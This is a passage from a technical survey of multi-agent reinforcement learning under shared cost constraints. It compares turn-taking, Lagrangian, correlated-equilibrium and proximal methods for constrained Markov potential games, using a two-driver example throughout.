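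The converse fails because an equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one agent at a time. In the common-reward version of the two-driver game, both drivers going slow is an equilibrium with reward 3, while the best feasible policy, p = q = 0.707, earns 3.09. Both drivers must change together to reach it, because if driver one speeds up alone, the reward falls to 3 − p. For this reason, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (2022) warns that results for a single learner do not simply carry over to potential games, even when all agents share one reward.

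A cost limit can also force the agents to randomise. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that without limits, some maximiser of the potential is a deterministic equilibrium. In the private-reward version with the limit pq ≤ 1/2, the feasible deterministic policies are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In each, some driver can gain by driving fast slightly more often without breaking the limit, so none of the three is an equilibrium.

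The proof suggests maximising Φ directly, but the agents usually do not know Φ, and the shared constraints make the problem intractable as the number of agents grows. Replacing the constraints with penalties can produce infeasible policies, as the next section explains. An earlier paper, *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018), allows coupled constraints and continuous variables, but it restricts the agents to a chosen family of policies, and the result approximates an equilibrium only if that family is rich enough.

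### The turn-taking algorithm

Alatur and colleagues search for an equilibrium instead of the maximum. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG, is a form of coordinate ascent, which means that it improves one agent's part of the joint policy at a time. In its basic form, the agents know the rewards, costs and transition rule. They start from a feasible joint policy and repeat the following round:

1. All agents hold their current policies fixed.
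2. Each agent i computes a reply to the others' fixed policies by solving the resulting CMDP. The reply must satisfy every limit and come within ε/2 of the best feasible reward.
3. Each agent calculates how much it would gain by switching to its reply.
4. If the largest gain exceeds ε/2, the agent with that gain switches and everyone else stays put. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

In the private-reward version of the two-driver game, suppose both drivers start slow and ε is 0.1. Each could gain 1 by always going fast, so a tie-breaking rule has to pick one. If it picks driver one, the joint policy becomes (1, 0). Driver two can then go fast at most half the time, which gives (1, 0.5), and the algorithm stops. The limit reduces only the reward of the driver who moves second. If both had switched at once, they would have broken the limit.

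In the common-reward version, the algorithm stops immediately from the same start, with a reward of 3, because neither driver gains by speeding up alone. From (0.5, 0.5), it moves to (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1), which also earn 3, so neither start reaches 3.09.

#### Why it stops

Every accepted move raises one agent's reward by more than ε/2, and therefore raises Φ by more than ε/2. It remains to show that Φ cannot rise forever. Let each run last H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Any joint policy can replace the starting policy through n changes, one agent at a time. Each change alters Φ by as much as it alters that agent's reward, which is at most H. No policy's potential can therefore exceed the starting value by more than nH, and the algorithm needs at most

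T = 2nH/ε

rounds. With ten agents, twenty steps and a tolerance of 0.5, that is 800 rounds and up to 8,000 CMDPs. When the algorithm stops, no computed gain exceeds ε/2, and no computed reply falls short of the best one by more than ε/2. So no agent can gain more than ε by a feasible change, and the joint policy is an ε-approximate equilibrium.

#### Why it stays feasible

The starting policy is feasible. When agent j moves, its solver enforces the limits on the new joint policy, which combines j's reply with the others' old policies. Every later policy is therefore feasible too, and the algorithm provides safety during learning as well as equilibrium safety. But the solver must respect the limits exactly. Alatur and colleagues point out that if it may exceed them slightly, the algorithm can get stuck at an infeasible policy.

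This argument does not depend on the potential. Suppose driver one earns 1 when the drivers' speeds match, driver two earns 1 when they differ, and the limit is pq ≤ 0.9. Starting from (0, 0), the turns cycle forever through (0, 1), (0.9, 1), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0). All four policies are feasible, but none is an equilibrium. In this method, the solver keeps the agents safe, and the potential only ensures that the turns end.

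Alatur and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small problems. In the first, two agents crossed a grid of sixteen cells in six steps and had to keep their expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. They started with an expected number of 0 and ended close to the limit, with one agent always taking the same route and the other choosing randomly between two routes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. In the second, eight agents played the congestion game whose potential is in doubt. They also converged, and their average cost rose from 0 to near its limit of 0.5. The agents knew the transition rule in both experiments, so neither tests how well the method learns from samples.

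### How many samples learning takes

If the agents do not know the transition rule, they must estimate both it and the gains they compare. Alatur and colleagues call this version CA-CMPG-E and still assume known rewards and costs. Each solver must now come within ε/4 of the best reply, and the agents run the relevant joint policies often enough to estimate each reward to within ε/8. A measured gain above ε/2 is then a true gain above ε/4, so the limit on the number of rounds doubles to 4nH/ε.

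The number of samples depends on how the agents may explore. With a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action, the bound is of order

n |S| (Σᵢ |Aᵢ|) H⁸ / (ε³ζ²),

where |S| is the number of states and |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions. This leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term. The logarithms contain δ, the accepted probability that the procedure fails. The remaining symbol, ζ, is the Slater constant:

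ζ = minᵢ min over π₋ᵢ of max over πᵢ of [d − C(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)].

ζ is the slack that the worst-placed agent can create on its own when the others behave in the least favourable way. In the two-driver game ζ is 1/2, because either driver can bring the cost to 0 by going slow. The bound requires ζ to be positive and known, so it does not apply to the three-driver game with a tight collision limit.

Solving one CMDP takes on the order of H⁷/(ε²ζ²) samples, and the number of rounds contributes another factor of H/ε. The sample count depends on the slack ζ because the solver works with an estimated model and therefore uses a slightly lower limit than the real one. When there is little slack, tightening the limit may greatly reduce the reward, so the safety margin must be smaller and the estimates more accurate.

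Without a generative model, the agents can learn only by acting. If they must also stay within the limit while they explore, the bound becomes

n |S|² (Σᵢ |Aᵢ|) H¹⁰ / (ε⁵c²).

Here c is a positive number no larger than ζ. The added assumption is that whenever the other agents hold policies from a feasible joint policy, the learning agent can obtain a policy with expected cost at most d − c. The agent needs the policy itself, not just a guarantee that one exists, because it uses the policy as a safe base for exploration. The power of 1/ε is higher because the solver tries a large number of policies, all feasible with high probability, and then has to run each of them many times to find a good one. Both bounds apply to a single cost limit because the available CMDP solvers handle only one.

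Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32. Doubling the length of a run multiplies them by 256 and 1,024. These are upper bounds, and actual learning may need far less. The best rate that Alatur and colleagues report for potential games without limits is also of order 1/ε³. They leave open whether safe exploration requires 1/ε⁵.

Learning by turns avoids one kind of exponential growth. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions, but the bounds contain only the sum of the agents' action counts, 40. The number of states can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each of the ten agents can be in any of sixteen cells, there are about a trillion joint states.

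### What the turns require

The agents need a feasible starting policy, which is hard to find in general. Alatur and colleagues describe two easier cases. In the first, there is only one limit, so one can treat all the agents as a single agent and minimise the expected cost. Some deterministic policy achieves the minimum, and it splits into a separate policy for each agent, but the calculation covers all joint actions and requires the transition rule. In the second, each agent controls its own state and the costs are sums of individual terms, so each agent can minimise its own share.

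Someone must also set the schedule and compare the gains. The convergence proof would also work with a fixed rotation, since any move with a gain above ε/2 raises the potential enough. But the order of moves can determine which agents give up reward to meet the limit. In the private-reward example, a driver that overstates its gain moves first and earns 1 instead of 0.5, so self-interested agents have a reason to misreport their gains.

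The most demanding requirement is that the other agents keep their policies fixed while one agent collects the samples for its CMDP, even when they could already get more reward by changing. With a simulator, all the agents can compute their replies in parallel. On a real road, they must explore one at a time. An agent that adapts out of turn changes the costs that the current learner is measuring, and the solver's guarantee no longer applies. The learning agent must also respect the limit, since nothing else in the algorithm enforces it.

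Taking turns requires coordination, but it can improve the guarantees. Guo and colleagues compare a turn-taking method with one in which all agents update at once, both without cost limits, and find that the turn-taking guarantee deteriorates less as the number of agents grows. Jordan and colleagues do without turns, but their guarantee for the policies produced during learning is weaker.

### Games that are only nearly potential

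Since few games have an exact potential, Guo and colleagues measure how far a game is from having one. They define α as the smallest number for which some function Φ satisfies

|[Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)] − [Rᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]| ≤ α

for every agent and every change of policy, from every starting state. An exact potential game has α = 0. Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has some finite α, but this says little by itself. A constant Φ already satisfies the condition if α is as large as the biggest change that any agent can make to its own reward.

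Guo and colleagues derive upper bounds on α for two classes of games. If the agents share a common reward except for personal terms of size at most κ per step, then α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 this equals 200κ, so personal terms of 0.05 give a bound of 10. The bound is then uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because a total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 anyway. The formula is pessimistic, though, as their numerical estimates of α grow much more slowly with γ. For Markov congestion games, the bound increases with the number of states and resources and shrinks as the number of players rises, because each player then accounts for a smaller share of the traffic.

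In *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential* (2024), Das and Eksin extend learning by turns to such games with several shared limits. They first show that an ε-approximate constrained equilibrium exists for every ε above α if Φ is continuous and some feasible policy exists. The proof follows the one for exact potentials, but allows for an error of α. At a feasible maximiser of Φ, no agent can gain more than α through a feasible change of policy, because such a gain would raise Φ further.

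Their algorithm follows the same rounds as CA-CMPG-E, but its guarantee requires ε to be greater than 4α. An accepted move has a measured gain above ε/2. Estimation errors can account for ε/4 of that and the imperfect potential for another α, which leaves a rise in Φ of more than

ε/4 − α.

If ε is 4α or less, this may be zero or negative, and nothing in the proof prevents the turns from going in circles. With rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the number of rounds is at most

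4n(α + 2/(1 − γ)) / (ε − 4α).

For four agents, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, this gives 320 rounds at α = 0, 536 at α = 0.1 and 1,616 at α = 0.2. At α = 0.25 there is no bound. The number of samples also rises, because the agents solve more CMDPs and each solution must be more reliable to keep the overall chance of failure the same. Cutting off simulated runs after finitely many steps adds a separate condition on ε, which becomes negligible if the runs are long enough.

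The guarantee can be empty, as the two-state example shows. The function (p − q)/2 matches every change in reward to within 1/2, and no function does better, because the mismatches around the loop of four moves must add up to 2. So α is 1/2, and the theorem covers only tolerances above 2. No driver in that game can gain more than 1, so every feasible policy already meets such a tolerance.

A larger α weakens only the equilibrium guarantee. The solver still enforces the limits at every move, however poor the potential is. The stopping test does not depend on α either, so if the agents' estimates are accurate and no measured gain exceeds ε/2, they have reached an ε-approximate equilibrium. With a larger α, however, they are no longer guaranteed to reach one. Das and Eksin assume that α is known, so that the agents can choose a tolerance that restores this guarantee. Guo and colleagues show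 how to compute an upper bound on α, but their method involves a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for each possible change of policy.

Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, surveys recent work on α-potential games and credits Das and Eksin with adding coupled constraints. Etesami calls their method decentralised, but the method compares all the agents' gains in every round to decide which agent updates its policy. Methods that learn from one continuous run, without holding any agent's policy fixed, were extended to α-potential games only recently, in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026).

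## Lagrange multipliers and why they can fail

When agents take turns learning, every joint policy stays within the limit, but only one agent can adapt at a time. An older method lets all the agents learn at once by replacing the limit with a penalty on every agent for the shared cost. The penalty is weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, which increases as long as the cost is too high. With a single agent, the best feasible policy is always optimal under some multiplier, but with independent agents there may be no such multiplier, and the method can then swing between safe and unsafe policies forever.

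### Putting a price on the cost

Take a constrained potential game with one shared limit d, and let the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 again be the price per unit of expected cost. The function

L(π, λ) = Φ(π) + λ(d − C(π))

is the Lagrangian. The method repeats three steps:

1. The agents learn a joint policy for the game without the limit, in which agent i's reward is rᵢ − λc instead of rᵢ.
2. They measure the expected cost C(π) of that policy.
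3. The price changes by η(C(π) − d), where η is a small step size. It rises if the cost exceeds the limit and falls if there is slack, but never below zero.

Methods of this kind are called primal-dual, because they alternate between the policy (the primal variable) and the price (the dual variable).

Alatur and colleagues prove that the penalized game is again a potential game, with L as its potential. If agent i alone changes its policy, Φ changes by as much as the agent's reward, and λC changes by as much as its penalty, because all agents share the same cost and the same multiplier λ. The method's main attraction is that algorithms for unconstrained potential games therefore apply at any fixed λ.

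The Lagrangian penalty is normally a term in the agents' learning rule, not a payment. An agent that leaves it out of its own calculation loses nothing and can gain at the others' expense.

### Why a price is enough for one agent

Let P be the highest value of Φ among feasible policies. One can write it as

P = max over π of min over λ of L(π, λ).

If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes, so only feasible policies compete. Adjusting the price amounts to solving the same problem in the opposite order:

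D = min over λ of max over π of L(π, λ).

D is never below P, because for any nonnegative multiplier the best feasible policy makes L at least P. The difference D − P is the duality gap, and strong duality means the gap is zero.

A CMDP has strong duality because its possible visit frequencies, called occupancy measures, form a convex set. The set is convex because an agent can flip a coin before each run to choose between two policies. Its visit frequencies are then the average of the two policies' frequencies, and some single policy produces exactly that average. Reward and cost are weighted sums of the frequencies, so L is linear in both the frequencies and λ, and a standard minimax theorem gives D = P.

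Even then, the agent may be indifferent between a safe policy and an unsafe one at the optimal multiplier, and switch between them from round to round. Convexity solves this problem too, because the agent can average its visit frequencies over all rounds and use the policy that produces this average. That policy's expected cost equals the average expected cost over the rounds.

### What independence breaks

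Independent agents cannot average in this way. Suppose two drivers always go slow under one policy and always go fast under another. Averaging the frequencies gives "both fast" and "both slow" half the time each. To match this average, each driver must go fast half the time, but if they choose independently, both go fast in only a quarter of encounters, so no pair of separate policies produces the average.

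Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, formulate the problem for agents that maximise a common reward as the linear program of a CMDP plus a set of quadratic equations. These equations require the frequency of each joint action to be the product of the agents' separate frequencies. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm for this general class of problems and cite an argument that it is probably NP-complete.

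Constraints and independence cause difficulty only in combination. A single agent with constraints can find an optimal policy by solving a linear program. A team without constraints always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, which splits into one policy per agent. The difficulty arises when constraints force the team to randomise but its members, acting independently, cannot coordinate their random choices.

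### The two-driver game in full

In the common-reward version, the best feasible policy is p = q = 0.707, so P = 3.086.

With a price λ, the Lagrangian is

L = 3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(1/2 − pq).

For a fixed multiplier, L is linear in each of p and q when the other is fixed, so its maximum is always at a policy in which both drivers act deterministically. The table gives L for each deterministic policy and for the best feasible policy.

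| Joint policy | Expected cost | L at λ = 0 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| One fast, one slow | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Both fast | 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| p = q = 0.707 | 1/2 | 3.086 | 3.086 | 3.086 |

The maximum of the Lagrangian is 4 − λ/2 (both fast) for λ ≤ 1 and 3 + λ/2 (both slow) for λ > 1. It is lowest at λ = 1, so D = 3.5 and the duality gap is 0.414. At λ = 1, it is optimal for both to go slow or for both to go fast, but both going fast breaks the limit. No value of λ makes p = q = 0.707 optimal.

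Now suppose the multiplier adjusts, starting from 0 with η = 0.3, and the drivers find the best joint policy for each value. Both go fast for seven rounds while the multiplier rises in steps of 0.15. At 1.05 they switch to slow, the multiplier falls to 0.90, and they switch back, alternating from then on. Their average cost approaches 1/2 and their average reward approaches 3.5, but they break the limit every second round, however long they learn. A smaller step only lengthens the initial run of violations. A high starting multiplier avoids that run but not the alternation. If each driver averages its own policy over the rounds, each independently goes fast with probability 1/2, and their expected reward is 2.75, less than if both always went slow.

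Real learners may find only an equilibrium of the penalized game, not its best joint policy. Both drivers going slow is an equilibrium at every value of the multiplier, and both going fast is an equilibrium up to a multiplier of 2. Drivers who start fast and leave an equilibrium only when it stops being one would break the limit for fourteen rounds, switch to slow when the multiplier reached 2.1, and stay slow even after it returned to 0. They would end up safe, with a reward of 3. The policy p = q = 0.707 is also an equilibrium of the penalized game, at a multiplier of 1.586, but it is as fragile as the even split in the private-reward version.

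### A coin that both drivers see

Suppose the drivers toss a public coin before each encounter. On heads both go slow, and on tails both go fast. Their expected reward is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and their expected cost is 1/2, so they earn the dual value while staying within the cost limit.

Both drivers go fast in half of encounters with or without the coin, so it does not reduce the number of costly encounters. Without the coin, at p = q = 0.707, only one driver goes fast in 41.4% of encounters, and they earn 2. The coin replaces these mismatches with encounters where both go slow, which earn 3, and this accounts for the whole gap of 0.414. With the coin, each driver also knows after the toss whether the coming encounter will cost 0 or 1. Half of the tosses make a cost of 1 certain, which a limit on expected cost permits but a limit that had to hold after each toss would not.

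Chen, Huang and Zhou show why the coin's reward equals the dual value D. When the multiplier is fixed, the problem has no constraints, and a team can do as well with separate deterministic policies as with a coin, so allowing correlation does not change D. A team that can correlate behaves like a single agent and has strong duality, so D is the best reward that such a team can earn within the constraints. In common-reward games, the duality gap is therefore the reward a team loses by having no shared signal, and it is positive exactly when every optimal joint policy needs one.

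In this version, the drivers also follow the coin without enforcement. A driver who expects the other to go slow earns 3 by going slow and 2 by going fast, and one who expects the other to go fast earns 4 by going fast and 2 by going slow. In the private-reward version, a driver told to go slow gives up a reward of 1 by complying, and only the limit keeps it from going fast.

### Learning correlated equilibria

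If independence causes the gap, one fix is to drop it and aim for a constrained correlated equilibrium, in which the agents follow recommendations from a common random source. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi et al., 2023) proves that such an equilibrium need not be an ordinary correlated equilibrium. The private-reward game is a simple example, since without the limit its only correlated equilibrium is for both agents to choose fast.

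*Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) describes an early learning scheme of this kind, in which a referee recommends actions and each agent has its own multiplier. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, likewise replace Nash equilibria with correlated ones and give each agent its own multipliers. In each round, the agents learn a correlated equilibrium of the game with multiplier-weighted penalties, and each agent then adjusts its multipliers according to the violations it measures. Duality has to hold only for a single agent's deviations from fixed recommendations, and these deviations form a convex set.

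A test for equilibrium must include randomised departures. Suppose both drivers in the private-reward game go fast with probability 0.6, at an expected cost of 0.36. If driver one always went fast, the cost would be 0.6, which is over the limit, so this policy would pass a test limited to deterministic departures. But the policy is not an equilibrium, because driver one can do better by going fast with probability 0.83 and still stay within the limit.

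Chen, Ma and Zhou present their equilibrium as computable in polynomial time, unlike Nash equilibria. A later paper, *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025), contradicts this. It proves that finding any constrained correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. The result holds for two-player games, and for approximate equilibria whose permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total reward was already known to be NP-hard.

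Bernasconi and colleagues' proof uses cost limits to remove the benefit of correlation. Its simplest form turns an unconstrained game that is hard to solve into a two-player zero-sum game. A cost limit forces player one to choose each action as often as player two does. Adding the two players' equilibrium conditions then cancels every term that depends on how their actions are correlated. The remaining conditions depend only on how often each player chooses each action, and they are the conditions for a Nash equilibrium in the original game. They conclude that correlation with linear constraints can simulate independence without constraints. The construction uses private limits, so it does not rule out fast methods for special cases such as potential games with a shared limit, where CA-CMPG needs only a moderate number of turns.

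The alternating drivers are a counterexample to the 2022 result. The method outputs the policy of a randomly drawn round, and its stated guarantee is that this policy's expected violation approaches zero. Under this method, the drivers can alternate between both going slow and both going fast, because each outcome is a correlated equilibrium of the priced game when the price is near 1. Half of the rounds then exceed the limit by 1/2, so the expected violation stays near 1/4.

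The average over rounds does stay near the limit. If the agents draw a new round before every encounter, and all draw the same one, they reproduce the public coin and have equilibrium safety in expectation. If they draw once and keep the result, there is an even chance that they will go fast at every encounter from then on. The method gives neither safety during learning nor worst-case safety. It also requires a self-interested agent to penalize itself for its violations and follow recommendations it would rather ignore.

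### A sequence of priced games

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) takes the whole sequence of policies as the solution, so alternation between policies looks like a failure only if the goal is one fixed policy. The paper defines a Lagrangian game, in which the constraint costs, weighted by the multiplier, are subtracted from the rewards. The agents find a Nash equilibrium of this game for the current multiplier, play it for a fixed number of steps, and adjust the multiplier according to the costs they incurred. The method does not require the rewards to have a potential function.

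Das and colleagues state that the long-run average costs satisfy the limits with probability 1, and that the sequence of policies forms a nonstationary constrained Nash equilibrium, in which policies may change with time and the limits apply to the long-run average. The first result is stronger than a limit on expected cost in one respect, because it covers almost every individual run, not only the mean over many runs. But a finite stretch of violations, such as the seven opening rounds of the two-driver game, does not affect a long-run average.

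In that game, the alternating sequence is such an equilibrium. Driver two is fast in one round and slow in the next, and driver one's best reply within the limit is to do the same. Both can see the multiplier and use it to decide when to switch, so it serves the same purpose as the public coin.

The method assumes an oracle that returns a stationary Nash equilibrium of any unconstrained game the agents give it. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, and Das and colleagues treat the method's running time as outside the scope of their paper. They expect efficient versions when these unconstrained games have special structure, as potential games do.

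The oracle's choice of equilibrium also affects how much reward each driver gives up for safety. In the private-reward game, both drivers go fast when the multiplier λ is below 1. Above 1 there are three equilibria: only driver one goes fast, only driver two does, or both go fast with probability 1/λ. If the oracle always returns the third, the multiplier settles at 1.414 and the drivers reach the even split. If it always returns the first, play alternates between (1, 1) and (1, 0), so driver one earns 1 in every round and driver two earns 0.5 on average. Both sequences have a long-run cost of 1/2.

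All agents share one multiplier, which again requires a coordinator or a common cost record. The method also requires self-interested agents to count the charge as a real loss and accept whichever equilibrium the oracle selects. Suppose driver two ignores the charge and always goes fast. The charge rises until driver one slows down and then alternates between fast and slow. The average cost is still 1/2, but driver two earns 1 and driver one earns 0.5, so the method rewards the driver who ignores the charge. The average stays within the limit only because driver one can compensate alone, which it could not do if the cost came from a collision between two other drivers.

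Of the three guarantees, equilibrium safety is the one this method comes closest to providing, but it applies to the time-varying policy as a whole, and every individual policy in the sequence may break a limit. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to private limits and also yields a nonstationary equilibrium. Each agent then sets its own multipliers, so the agents need no coordinator, but if the multipliers differ between agents, the game with penalties can lose the potential function that made it easy to solve.

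### One shared limit in a potential game

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, argue that strong duality holds in potential games when the Slater constant ζ is positive. In the two-driver game, ζ is 1/2 but the duality gap is 0.414, so the theorem is false as stated. Its proof treats the frequencies that joint policies can produce as a convex set, which is correct if the agents can correlate their actions but not if they act independently.

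The algorithm relies on only part of the theorem. In each round, the agents use efficient methods to find an approximate equilibrium of the potential game with constraint penalties added to the rewards, then update one common multiplier. The convergence proof uses duality only for changes by one agent while the others stay fixed. That agent faces a CMDP, where strong duality holds.

Feng and colleagues state that the expected violation of a randomly drawn round's policy falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, apart from an error due to inexact equilibria. The alternating drivers are a counterexample here as well, with an expected violation that stays near 1/4. This proof fails at a different step, where it compares the multipliers with a reference value. That value has to stay fixed over all rounds, but the proof chooses it anew in each round, depending on whether that round's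 policy breaks the limit. The multiplier updates do control the average cost. Every violation raises the multiplier and any slack lowers it, so as long as the multiplier stays below its cap, violations and slack must nearly cancel over many rounds.

The method therefore guarantees safety at equilibrium only on average over a repeated public draw, and it does not guarantee safety during learning. Unlike CA-CMPG, it does not need a feasible starting policy. The agents have to accept the common multiplier, use the policy from the same drawn round, and tolerate rounds that exceed the limit. Feng and colleagues estimate that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε⁵.

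To test the Slater condition, they set up a zero-sum game for each agent, in which the agent tries to minimise the cost and all the others together try to maximise it. If the cost at the solution is below the limit, the difference is the slack that the agent can guarantee on its own. The solution then also contains a policy that keeps the agent within the limit whatever the others do, which is worst-case safety. The learning algorithm does not play this policy and uses only the amount of slack, to cap the Lagrange multiplier.

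### Teams that share a reward

A common reward removes the conflict of interest but not the duality gap. Most algorithms for constrained cooperative learning are still primal-dual, and MAPPO-Lagrangian, a practical method covered in a later section, also adjusts multipliers. Chen, Huang and Zhou find that, for a standard primal-dual algorithm, the bound on the constraint violation contains a term proportional to the gap. Running more rounds does not remove this term.

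One of their examples is worse than the two-driver game. Two agents choose between options A and B, and earn 1 if they match. They must both choose A in at least 1/16 of rounds and both choose B in at least 1/16. Under the best independent policies, both agents choose A with probability 1/4, or both with probability 3/4, and they match in 62.5% of rounds. With a shared coin, they could match every time. The primal-dual algorithm alternates between a policy where both choose A and one where both choose B. The average of these policies meets both requirements, but each policy violates one of them.

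Chen, Huang and Zhou also propose an algorithm without multipliers. If the current policy breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, every agent adjusts its policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, every agent adjusts its policy to raise the reward. In the example, the algorithm approaches the best independent policy from suitable starting points, and in simulations the policies were feasible from about iteration 2,500 onward. Its general guarantee contains a different kind of error, which measures how far the effect of a joint action differs from the sum of the agents' separate effects.

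That error can be just as damaging. In a second example, the agents earn 1 only if both choose A, and they must choose the same action in at least 90% of rounds. The primal-dual algorithm finds the solution, which is for both to choose A, in the first round. The algorithm without multipliers can fail if one agent initially prefers A exactly as strongly as the other prefers B. Each then moves toward the other's preferred action, and the two never match in more than half of the rounds. Both algorithms also require the agents to exchange information over a network and pursue the team's average reward, so a self-interested agent would have to give up its own objective before learning begins.

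## Learning at the same time without communication

Suppose both drivers go fast with probability 0.6. Their expected cost is 0.36, so the slack is 0.14. In either version of the game, driver one's best feasible reply is to go fast with probability 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833, which would raise the cost to exactly 1/2. Driver two makes the same calculation. If both switch at once, the expected cost is 0.694, which is above the limit, although either switch alone would have been feasible.

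The drivers have spent the same slack twice. If driver one raises p by a and driver two raises q by b, the new cost is

(p + a)(q + b) = pq + aq + bp + ab.

The terms aq and bp are the increases that each driver would cause alone, and here each equals 0.14. The last term, ab, appears only when both drivers speed up. Because of this term, the cost slightly exceeds its limit even if the drivers split the slack in half. If each driver speeds up only until its own effect on the cost is 0.07, both reach 0.717 and the cost is 0.514.

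Repeating the process doesn't correct the mistake. The best feasible reply to 0.833 is 0.6, so both drivers keep slowing down together and then speeding up together. Their cost alternates between 0.36 and 0.694, and its average of 0.527 still exceeds the limit.

Taking turns avoids this problem but requires a schedule. Two newer methods let every agent update in every round without exchanging messages. Both set the size of each update based on the remaining constraint slack and need a potential function, which links the agents' separate updates to progress on one joint objective.

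### Proximal steps with a reserve of slack

Jordan and colleagues designed their algorithm, iProxCMPG, for constrained Markov potential games with one shared cost. Given the current joint policy π⁽ᵗ⁾, the next one should ideally

maximise Φ(π) − w‖π − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖² subject to C(π) + w‖π − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖² + β ≤ d.

Here ‖π − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the agents' action probabilities, w is a positive weight, and β is a small reserve of slack. Methods that penalise distance from the current point are called proximal methods. The distance term in the objective discourages large moves, and the one in the constraint requires more slack the further the agents collectively move. Both Φ and C can have several local optima, but with a large enough w the distance terms outweigh their curvature, so each round's problem has a single solution.

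This example uses the private-reward version of the two-driver game, with w = 1, β = 0.01 and distance measured in p and q. From p = q = 0.6, the solution is p = q = 0.689, with a cost of 0.474. Later rounds approach p = q = 0.7, where the cost is 0.49 and only the reserve is left.

No agent can solve this problem alone, because it involves the unknown Φ and everyone's policies. The agents therefore approximate the solution in an inner loop of K steps:

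1. All agents play their current policies for a batch of runs. Each records its own actions and rewards and the common cost.
2. Each agent averages the cost over the batch and checks whether it exceeds d − β by more than a tolerance δₖ, which shrinks from step to step.
3. If the cost passes the check, every agent adjusts its own policy to raise its own reward. If not, every agent adjusts its own policy to lower the common cost. Either way, it adds a pull back toward the policy with which it began the round.
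4. After K steps, the agents randomly pick one of the later joint policies that passed the check and start the next round from it.

These separate adjustments add up to one gradient step on the joint problem. Because Φ is a potential, agent i can follow the gradient of Φ by following the gradient of its own reward. The pull-back term also splits into one part per agent. The cost check uses the plain cost, without the distance term, because no agent can compute how far the others have moved. This makes the check looser than the original constraint, and Jordan and colleagues obtain a correspondingly weaker bound on violations.

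#### What the proof assumes

The agents must start from a strictly feasible joint policy, meaning one with positive slack, and each must know its own part of it.

They also need a uniform Slater condition. For some ζ > 0, every strictly feasible π′ must have a joint policy π with

C(π) + w‖π − π′‖² ≤ d − ζ.

The condition is that the agents can always create slack faster than the distance term uses it up. In the two-driver game with w = 1, it holds with ζ = 1/6. The condition allows all agents to move together, so unlike the Slater condition for learning by turns, it also covers the three-driver game with a tight collision limit.

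All agents must share one cost function. According to Jordan and colleagues, handling several shared costs requires only minor changes. If the agents have the same cost but different limits, they can all adopt the strictest limit, provided they can tell each other what it is. If their costs differ, an agent can no longer check whether the joint policy satisfies everyone's constraints.

Finally, the distribution mismatch coefficient must be finite. This is the largest ratio, over all states and policies, of how often a policy visits a state to how often runs start there. Runs must therefore be able to start in every state that some policy can reach. If every run starts at the same intersection and can reach others, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

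#### What it guarantees

With exact gradients, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations, from 1/ε² rounds of 1/ε² inner steps each. If the agents must estimate everything from sampled runs, they need about 1/ε⁷ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This comes from 1/ε² rounds, 1/ε³ inner steps per round, and batches of 1/ε² runs. Sampling requires more inner steps because an agent's gradient estimates become very noisy when it rarely tries some action. Each agent therefore gives every action a minimum probability, but the remaining noise still grows as ε shrinks.

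The sample bound is of order 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies it by 128, compared with 32 for learning by turns with safe exploration. Jordan and colleagues compare their bound with one of order 1/ε⁵ for independent learning without constraints, so adding a constraint increases the bound by a factor of 1/ε². They leave open whether either gap can be narrowed.

The convergence argument uses the potential Φ, which rises in every round that moves the joint policy substantially. Φ cannot rise forever, so in some round the agents hardly move. The distance terms are then negligible, and the joint policy nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum of the original problem. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces a CMDP, where nearly satisfying those conditions means being nearly optimal. No agent can therefore gain much by a feasible change to its own policy, though this does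 not show that the joint policy maximises Φ.

The theorem therefore guarantees that at least one of the joint policies is an ε-approximate equilibrium, without identifying which one. The algorithm returns the last policy, which is not guaranteed to be such an equilibrium. An agent can tell when its own policy has stopped changing but not whether the others' policies have, so the agents cannot identify a round whose joint policy is an ε-approximate equilibrium without communicating.

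The safety guarantee also holds only on average over the random pick in step 4, so the policy picked at the end of a round may have an expected cost above the limit. This weakens the proof too, because the Slater condition and the inner-loop result both assume that a round starts from a feasible policy, but the proof establishes feasibility after each round only on average.

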